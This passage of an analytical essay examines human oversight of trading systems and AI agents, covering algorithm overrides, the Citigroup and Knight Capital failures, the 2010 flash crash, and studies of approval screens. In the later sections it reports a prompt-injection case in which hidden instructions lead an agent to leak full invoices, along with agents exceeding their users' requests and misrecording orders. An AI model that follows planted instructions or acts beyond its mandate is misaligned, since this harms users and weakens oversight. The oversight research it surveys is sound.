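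People overrode 21.9 percent of the optimal algorithm's decisions and 12.0 percent of those made by the algorithm that did nothing, when they should have overridden the optimal one less often. Gaudeul and Giannetti score trading from −1, for always doing the wrong thing, to 1, for always doing the right thing. In the first week, people without an algorithm scored 0.02. Those with the optimal algorithm scored 0.55 if they couldn't override it and 0.32 if they could, so overrides removed more than 40 percent of its benefit.

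The right to override made the optimal algorithm only slightly more popular. In the third week, 43 percent of people with the right kept the algorithm, compared with 40 percent of those without the right. If people who drop the algorithm score 0.02 and people who keep it score as they did in the first week, the average score is 0.15 with the right to override and 0.23 without it. About 70 percent of people with the right would have to keep the algorithm for their average to reach 0.23.

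These averages suggest that allowing overrides sacrifices too much performance, though people who choose to keep an algorithm may interfere with it less than people who have it imposed on them. *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2021), an earlier paper on the same experiment, concluded that the loss isn't too large.

Luck also affected the choice. Among the quarter of participants whose own trades had turned out worst, 46 percent kept the algorithm, compared with 31 percent of the quarter whose trades had turned out best. This was a poor guide, because even perfect trading in this market is right only 54.8 percent of the time. For the expected t-statistic of the difference from a coin toss to reach 2, a person would have to watch

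$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.048}\right)^2 \approx 430$$

independent decisions, where 0.5 is the standard deviation of a result that is either right or wrong. In its week, the algorithm made about 30. A trader who watches a good model for a month may be in much the same position, and could easily lose faith in it for no good reason.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative funds that bought some American stocks and sold others short suddenly lost money at the same time, although the market as a whole moved much less. The managers had to decide within days whether their models had stopped working.

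Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the week in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They had no access to the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losers and sells short the previous day's winners. It lost 1.16 percent on Tuesday, August 7, then 2.83 percent on Wednesday and 2.86 percent on Thursday, before gaining 5.92 percent on Friday.

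Funds that use such strategies usually borrow heavily. If a fund had borrowed enough to quadruple each of these returns, its result for the four days, before trading costs, would have depended on what its manager did on Thursday evening.

| Decision on Thursday evening | Result after four days |
|---|---|
| Keep all positions | −7% |
| Sell half | −16% |
| Sell everything | −25% |

Selling everything turned out to be the worst choice, but it was not obviously foolish on Thursday. If the manager thought Friday would bring either another loss like Thursday's or the rebound that occurred, keeping the positions was better on average only if the rebound had at least a one in three chance. A fund whose lenders would have closed it after another such loss might have been right to sell even if a rebound was much more likely than that.

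Khandani and Lo think the losses began when one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then sold to limit their own losses, which moved prices further. If they are right, managers and automatic loss limits helped cause the losses they were reacting to.

Nobody could look up how much the other funds still had to sell, which was the fact that mattered. Prices alone were little help, because a widening gap between two oil stocks looks the same on a chart whether a company has lost its licence or a fund is selling in a hurry. A person could at least have noticed that hundreds of such gaps were widening at once with no news about the companies, which makes forced selling far more likely than hundreds of separate disasters. But they would still not have known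 whether the selling would end on Friday or two weeks later.

Even Simons, who argued in public lectures against overriding models, overrode his own that week. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), he had Renaissance's main fund cut its positions while some colleagues wanted to trust the system. A staff member later complained that the fund had given up a lot of profit, and Simons replied that he would make the same decision again. Both could be right, because the cuts probably cost the fund money but would have limited its losses if the market had got worse.

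### Overrides by professionals

One famous week is too little evidence to tell whether professionals' overrides improve returns on average. Finding out would take shadow records from many trading firms, and no study based on such records appears to have been published. Firms have little reason to release them, since they would reveal the firms' strategies and their managers' mistakes.

Experiments that pit people against trading robots suggest when people might be useful, but they do not establish that a person can tell when a robot is about to go wrong. *Trading robots and financial markets trading solutions*, a review of these experiments, concludes that people earn slightly less than robots, except when markets are unstable or the robots are slow. *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 Foresight report for the British government, reports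 new tests in which the robots' advantage came mainly from speed.

In 2012 the American fund manager Joel Greenblatt published a comparison of two types of real-money account at his firm, both using stocks chosen by a formula. Customers could let the firm buy and sell on a fixed schedule, or pick from the formula's list and decide when to trade. Over two years, the automatic accounts gained 84.1 percent and the self-managed ones 59.4 percent, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 62.7 percent. Greenblatt attributed the gap to self-managing customers selling after bad spells and avoiding the stocks that looked worst, some of which became the biggest winners. But these were private investors who had chosen their type of account, and the firm had an interest in promoting its formula.

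The best measurements of professional overrides come from outside finance. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where planners could adjust the software's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones.

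A likely reason is that planners made large changes when they knew something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when they just thought the number looked wrong. Traders have a harder task because a stock's price may already reflect what they know, whereas a sales forecast stays the same until someone adjusts it. A trading firm could still look for the same pattern by recording the size of and reason for each override, then comparing the results of overrides based on a specific fact with the results of the rest.

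## Does human approval catch bad trades?

An approver has to answer each request the system sends before the order can go ahead, whereas a trader who can override a model may leave it alone for weeks. Approvers can still let bad trades through, either by approving an order without reading it or by reading what is on the screen and missing the mistake. Both happened within a few minutes at the bank Citigroup in 2022.

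### A $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London brokerage to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk this created for the bank, a trader set out to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order into the order management system by hand. The system had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million in the box for units. Each unit cost about $7,684, so the entry created a basket of 349 sell orders in 13 countries, worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

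The trader did check the total. But the feed supplying the index price was down, and the system used a price of −1 instead. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected, apart from the sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Of the warnings, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks and investment firms. Most of the soft warnings concerned single orders that were very large in dollars or compared with the stock's usual daily trading. One should have warned that the whole basket exceeded $100 million. Because the price feed was down, it showed only that the system could not find the total, and it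 was at the bottom of the list.

The pop-up let the trader cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and the trader chose to override them without scrolling down. The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final box asked the trader to confirm the rest and showed the correct total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. All this took less than a minute, while reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes.

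The execution system then rejected seven more orders because of missing data and closed markets, which brought the total blocked to $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm that was supposed to sell it over the rest of the day.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
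| The execution system refused others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended most of these during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold some shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly, when it should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4 percent from its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

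### What was wrong with the controls

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94 percent of the basket's value. The trader's three checks before the orders went out (the value field, the warnings and the final confirmation) stopped none of it. The failure at the final confirmation is the most worrying, because the screen showed the right number. A person who has just dismissed hundreds of warnings probably won't read the confirmation carefully.

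Traders on this desk were used to dismissing pop-ups. The PRA reports that in November 2020 a trader closed a warning about price limits and sent the orders anyway. The trader said the warning appeared often because of data problems. Three months earlier, Citigroup's own auditors had found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the episode. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. London did have a hard block of $2 billion on each order, but this does little to limit a basket containing hundreds of orders. Another hard block compared an order with the stock's average daily trading. The FCA found that it would have stopped every order in the basket, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the execution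 algorithms.

Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the accident. The bank also tested each system separately but never tested an order's path through all of them. Testing the whole path with the price feed off might have shown that one fault could disable both the value field and the warning about the basket's total.

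Two teams were supposed to monitor the trading in real time. The first was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. The covering desk received 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million, but did not pass them on. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9:31, which was 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, and followed up four hours later.

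The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The Bank of England put the total at about £61.6 million, which was more than Citigroup had lost on the trade. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to the FCA (2024).

The trader in this case was checking their own work, and people tend to see what they meant to type. A second person who wasn't expecting 58 million might have noticed the $196 billion. The case is therefore better evidence about warnings than about reviewers who approve or reject trades that software proposes.

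### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias and alert fatigue both affect people who review software's output, and the two are easy to confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it can affect even the first request of the day. Alert fatigue builds up over time, as people who see many harmless warnings stop paying attention to them. A firm can reduce fatigue by sending reviewers fewer requests, but this may do little about automation bias.

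Experts are also prone to automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group classified 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced group got only 20 percent right when the suggestion was wrong.

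The largest recent test of approval comes from programming. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the agent, describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue lowered the rate, but it can't be the main explanation, since most testers missed the command even when they were fresh.

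An automatic classifier, a program that judges each command, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers rejected only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A second check is most useful when it catches mistakes the first one misses, so the testers added almost nothing to the software.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify making the automatic checks the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not hurt their own projects. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment. A fund manager with a bonus at risk may well read more carefully, though Citigroup's trader also had a lot to lose.

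If trade reviewers did as badly as these testers, the cost of approval would be hard to justify. In the earlier example of the $2 million purchase, a reviewer who caught 60 percent of wrong orders was worth using if at least one order in about 350 was wrong. A reviewer who caught 13.6 percent would be worth using only if at least one in about 80 was wrong.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't always make them stricter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 percent of those seven.

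Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. They saw an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 in the first group, so fatigue probably does not explain their higher approval rate. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

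The groups were also not fully random, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group that set rules. Some people may have wanted the lounge pass, in which case approving it was not a mistake. The results still give brokers' customers a reason to be wary of choosing "ask", which feels strict but only postpones the decision until a moment when they may be busy.

Some people avoid approval requests by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how often approval prevented damage, but they suggest that too many requests can leave a system with no approval.

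*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that sending only some actions for approval is safer than sending all of them. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which reviewing 120 exceptions a day caught fewer errors than reviewing 40.

Over time, reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that people get less practice when a machine takes over the routine work, yet are left with the hardest cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and add a second feedback loop. If developers train a model on users' approvals, tired reviewers will teach it to write confident, easily skimmed summaries. That would be a particular risk in hybrids that feed reviewers' decisions back into the trading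 model, as Lei proposes.

### A trading agent with and without approval

Fatigue is much less likely when requests are rare. The self-revising agent in *AllPath* has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses real market prices but simulated money. In the first two and a half weeks, its operator received fewer than one request a day on average, so the case gives some idea of what an attentive reviewer can add.

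Each of the agent's strategies is a file containing the reasons for holding a stock, the rules for buying and selling it, whether orders need approval, and whether the strategy is active. A program with no language model checks the rules against market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule's conditions are met, the program places the order, or sends it to the operator if the file requires approval.

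The language model does most of its work at night, when it reviews the day's trading and can propose changes to the strategies. It can read data and update its notes, but it can't place orders or approve its own proposals, and by default it has to finish the review within 12 rounds of tool use. It starts from a briefing that ordinary code compiles, so that it has the correct prices and positions.

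Code then checks each proposal in three ways:

1. The strategy file must be identical, byte for byte, to the version the agent read. If anyone has changed it since, the proposal can't go ahead.
2. The version number must go up, so that the history stays in order.
3. Only the reasons and the trading rules may change. The agent can tighten a limit on losses, but it can't give itself permission to trade without approval or switch off a strategy's monitoring.

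A separate check caps the size of each order and the number of trades per day.

The approval screen for a rule change shows the agent's reasons and a comparison of the old and new text. The system recalculates the comparison against the current file whenever the operator opens it. The screen for an order shows the price that triggered it, the current price, the difference between them and whether the market is open. In a sample screen, a rule to buy shares in the chipmaker AMD was triggered when the price fell below $155, but the current price is $164.15, so a reviewer can see immediately that the reason for buying no longer applies.

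From August 11 to 27, every change proposed by the nightly review needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the six proposals and vetoed two. The first proposal corrected a mistake that a person could easily have overlooked. A strategy for the chipmaker Nvidia was supposed to stop buying once the position reached 12 percent of the account, but the file contained "12" instead of "0.12". That set the limit at 1,200 percent, so it would never have stopped a purchase.

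Both vetoes concerned chip stocks that had risen above the prices at which the strategy's rules would buy. The agent proposed adding purchases near the current price. The operator preferred to wait, thinking that the industry moves in cycles and the price would come back down. Both proposals had passed all the code's checks, but checks of that kind could not have settled a disagreement about where the market was heading.

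The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide, with a range from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours. The longest wait was over a weekend. Such delays matter little for a rule that may stay in place for months, but they matter more for orders. The agent's notes record a lag of roughly 20 to 120 minutes for orders that need approval, and a sale of shares in the chipmaker Micron at $1,038 under a rule that applied above $1,050.

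From the evening of August 27 until October 2, 56 changes from the nightly review took effect without approval, usually within about two minutes. The code rejected none. A drawdown breaker would have restored human approval after large losses, but it never tripped. Strategy changes that the operator made by chatting with the agent still needed approval. The operator approved 53 of these and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced three. Many of these changes probably began with the operator's own requests, so the high approval rate does not necessarily mean the operator was careless.

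During this second period the agent added 19 rules on its own, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. *AllPath* interprets this as human review being delayed rather than eliminated. That seems fair, but it means rules the operator didn't want could stay in force for a week or more. The 11 removals are also not independent, because four of them involved the same rule for selling options, which the agent added to four strategies on August 31 and the operator removed from all four on September 8.

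Approval might not have kept those rules out, because the operator could have approved them in August and changed their mind after seeing them in use. Removing a rule also doesn't prove that it was bad, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy.

The case has other serious limits. The operator, Tian Zhang, is also the paper's first author, and recorded the reasons for the vetoes only on September 12, at least two weeks after making them. No real money was at risk, which could make a reviewer either more relaxed or less inclined to interfere. The two periods came one after the other, in different markets. The paper doesn't report the account's returns or follow up the two vetoed purchases, so nobody can tell whether those purchases would have been bad trades. Tracking them in a shadow record would have shown this with little extra work.

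### Errors that never reach the approver

Human approval missed some of the agent's worst failures because there was nothing to approve. At one point, all four active strategies were left marked as drafts for several days. The monitoring program ignores drafts, so the strategies' rules for selling after a price fall were not in force, but every page displayed the strategies as normal. An unmonitored strategy produces no approval requests, so even someone who read every request carefully would not have noticed the problem.

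In another case, the broker's system reported that it had accepted a request but returned no order number. The agent recorded the orders as submitted, although they did not exist. Each of the five rules involved could be used only once, so the system would not have tried again. The operator found the problem by reading the log. On a third occasion, a screen showed an order's submission time as its trade time. The order was submitted on a Monday at 4:27 p.m. and traded on Tuesday at 9:34 a.m., and the operator was misled for 17 hours.

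The fixes changed what the system checks and displays. It now puts a permanent label on any strategy that nobody is monitoring, and it treats a reply without an order number as an error. Of the 20 defects and incidents that *AllPath* lists, hostile testing before release caught 13, six appeared in live operation, and one was a design decision. One of the 13 was an old proposal that would have silently undone a tighter limit on losses if the operator had approved it.

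A request can also be accurate and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent reads a document containing hidden malicious instructions, copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file to see that the request breaks the user's instruction.

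Trades can add up in the same way, as in the earlier example of a portfolio that gradually becomes too concentrated. The pattern is harder to spot when the companies are in different industries. Suppose a client doesn't want to bet on the oil price, and an agent proposes buying shares in a driller, a maker of steel pipes and a tanker company on three different days. Together, the three small purchases are a bet on the oil price.

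### Designing a better approval screen

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen helps people judge an agent's requests. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the screen, and each person ruled on 12 requests, half of them harmful. The first version gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect in a short statement.

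| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| With the instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| With the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is less certain because the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It also made no difference for harmful requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two screens.

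People would probably do worse at work than in this experiment. Half of the requests were harmful, so participants had good reason to keep looking, while a trading reviewer may see one wrong order in a thousand. Each participant also made only 12 decisions, too few to cause much fatigue. The better screens took about twice as long to read as the simplest one, which is acceptable for ten exceptions a day but not for hundreds.

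For the tanker purchase, it would help to show the reviewer that the fund's last three purchases all gain when oil rises, alongside the client's instruction not to bet on oil. The system should take these facts from its own records of orders and holdings, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also describe it wrongly. Software should use a hard block to enforce limits it can calculate, such as a maximum share of the fund in one industry, so that the reviewer can think about the rest.

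Citigroup's pop-up would have been more useful with one line at the top, in large type, giving the basket's total value instead of 711 warnings about its parts. If the price feed was down, the system should have refused to continue until someone supplied a price from another source. Displaying a substitute that looks like a normal number is dangerous because the trader then has no warning that the price is missing.

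*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, suggests that approval requests should show whether an action can be undone. In trading, this would distinguish a rule change, which the firm can reverse the next morning, from a purchase, which it can reverse only by selling at whatever price it can get. For a large holding in a thinly traded stock, the screen could show an estimate of how many days it would take to sell.

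To reduce automation bias, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. A portfolio manager could look at the oil company's price and recent news, write down "buy", "sell" or "leave alone", and only then open the proposal. This takes time, so it makes sense only for large or unusual trades. A simpler version might have helped at Citigroup. If the trader had been required to enter the intended dollar value first, and the system had compared it with the finished basket using a working price feed, the check would have shown that the basket was more than 7,000 times too large.

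Besides measuring reviewers, planted errors keep them alert. If one real order in 1,000 is wrong and the firm plants an error in one of every 50, reviewers will see a wrong order about 20 times as often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer who misses a planted error a break or more training. Measuring reviewers precisely takes time, though, because it requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 60 out of 100, their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent.

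Firms can track how long reviewers take and how often they reject trades. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may have stopped reading, or they may have become faster at routine cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a reviewer whose boss wants longer reviews can leave the screen open. Choosing reviewers who don't gain from the trade going ahead may be more effective, since a trader whose bonus depends on a purchase has a reason to approve it.

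It may also help to ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. The gap suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since most of the commands are harmless and some of the rejections are surely about taste. A fund's manager could approve a strategy and a budget for the week, as Public's customers approve an agent's plan, while code checks the individual orders.

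A manager who approves a trading plan may then watch less closely whether the software follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers paid less attention to what a coding agent did because they assumed it would follow its plan. A trading firm that relies on approved plans therefore needs a program that compares each order with the plan and sends the manager any order that doesn't fit.

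## Can anyone stop a failing system in time?

Approval comes before a trade, so once software is trading, a firm's remaining protection is the right to halt it. That right is useful only if a person or an automated control can act before most of the damage is done. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to halt its failing system, even though the first warnings had arrived an hour and a half before the market opened.

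### Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges to fill them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

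In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed.

At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

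After the open, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account at the open, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Their risk screen sent no alerts, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

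Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step.

Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, which works out as

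$$\frac{\$460\text{ million}}{45\text{ minutes}} \approx \$10.2\text{ million per minute}$$

or about $170,000 a second. This is only an average, since the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. It still shows how expensive it was to look for the cause before disconnecting the router. Five minutes of investigation cost about $51 million, while the 89 minutes between the first email and the open would have cost nothing. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under the American rule on controls for market access, according to the SEC (2013). The failure had cost that much every 70 seconds.

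A simple hard block could have stopped the router much sooner. The account where the trades collected had a position limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in the first second. At that rate, even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if the ratio of loss to position had been the same.

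### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share indexes, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the futures and securities regulators, wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the report's summary.

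At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, and the contracts were sold in 20 minutes. In an earlier, similar sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

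Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The algorithm counted such trades as volume and sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, and the spread had widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

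The algorithm kept selling after the pause, and faster than before. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, as prices were rising. The pause seems to have helped by giving buyers time to return. One episode can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it, but no person could have assessed the situation and halted the market in the same half second.

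The cause of the crash is disputed. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause it and attributes it to a brief, large imbalance between other sellers and buyers. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and manipulation that included deceptive futures orders shortly before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Selling $4.1 billion of futures without a price limit is risky under either account.

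### Thirteen days without stop-losses

A failure can also last for days without anyone losing money. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four agents that traded mainly cryptocurrencies and were run by the researchers' own company, Hygentra AI. Most of the 2,627 trades were simulated at live prices, and 18 percent used real orders. For each trade, the agent chose a stop-loss (a price at which to close a losing position) and a take-profit (a price at which to close a winning one). A separate program was supposed to carry out both.

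From August 13 to 25, that program could do neither, because the company had changed a configuration setting while moving its systems, which disabled both kinds of exit. The log still contained an opening stop-loss for every trade. During those 13 days, 30 positions closed by other means, such as jobs that match the company's records to the exchange's.

The fault happened to improve the results, in a period that included a sharp rise in crypto prices. Without those 30 trades, the sum of one agent's returns per trade falls from 37.0 to 29.6 percentage points, and another's changes from a gain of 9.9 points to a loss of 4.7. A drawdown breaker is little use against a fault that makes money, and a supervisor who watched only profits would have had no reason to investigate. In February and March, the agent that later became the most profitable of the four had also exceeded its limit of five positions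 for 28 days, at one point holding seven.

A better alarm would check for positions that should no longer exist. If an agent bought at $100 with a stop-loss at $96, and the price has been at $95 for a minute, the position should already be closed. If it is still open, the system should alert someone, whether or not the fund is making money that day.

In each of these cases, a different decision by people set up the failure.

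| Case | Decision right that failed first | Control that could have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Changing the system: nobody checked the update | A hard block on the total position |
| Flash crash | Setting the terms of execution: a person chose an algorithm that ignored price | A price limit on the parent order |
| Hygentra's agents | Changing the system: a setting disabled the exits | An alert for positions past their stop-loss |

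The right to halt failed next at Knight, where technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Human approval of each trade would probably not have prevented any of the three failures. Knight's 212 customer orders were legitimate, the mutual fund had a reason to hedge, and the agents' trades looked normal when opened.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", is mainly about industrial plants. Loss of practice can weaken trade reviewers, and it matters even more for an operator who has to rescue a failing plant, because conditions are then probably unusual and the operator needs more skill than before.

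The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators working by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time. At Knight's average rate of loss, a 15-minute delay would have cost more than $150 million.

Watching closely all day isn't a realistic alternative. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. And when the computer makes decisions faster, or from more information, than a person can follow, the person can't check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, as Hygentra's would have in August.

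Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly run the system by hand or practise on a simulator. A very reliable system may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice from real failures.

The trading cases fit this argument only partly. In 2010, some firms went back to manual trading when their systems paused, but they could handle only some of their usual stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold. They were short of people as much as of skill. Knight's technicians lacked information and a procedure, and there is no evidence that they had forgotten how to do their jobs. A trading firm also has an advantage over a chemical plant, since it can usually stop sending orders without running anything by hand. It can practise using the kill switch on a quiet afternoon, though getting rid of a large, unwanted portfolio is much harder to rehearse.

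### When many firms stop at once

A second part of the 2010 crash, in individual stocks, began at about 2:45, just as futures were about to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had systems that paused automatically after a sudden price move so that people could assess the situation. Those people had good reasons to hesitate. The price data might be wrong. The exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving a firm with a purchase but not the matching sale. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet.

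Some firms offered worse prices, some offered to trade fewer shares, and many withdrew completely. Each decision was prudent for the firm, but together they left almost no buyers for the sell orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. A few shares sold for a penny. Many of the sell orders were private investors' stop-loss orders, triggered by the falling prices. The exchanges and FINRA later cancelled the trades at extreme prices.

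An exchange that pauses a market stops buying and selling together, but when a firm's system pauses, the firm's offers to buy disappear while others can go on selling. A market maker's kill switch may therefore protect the firm but make a crash worse. Stopping a fund that is selling heavily protects both the fund and the market.

Regulators worry that AI agents will make such reactions more alike. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond to the same events in the same way, they could make a turbulent market more volatile. The Bank of England is therefore exploring whether markets need guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to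 govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

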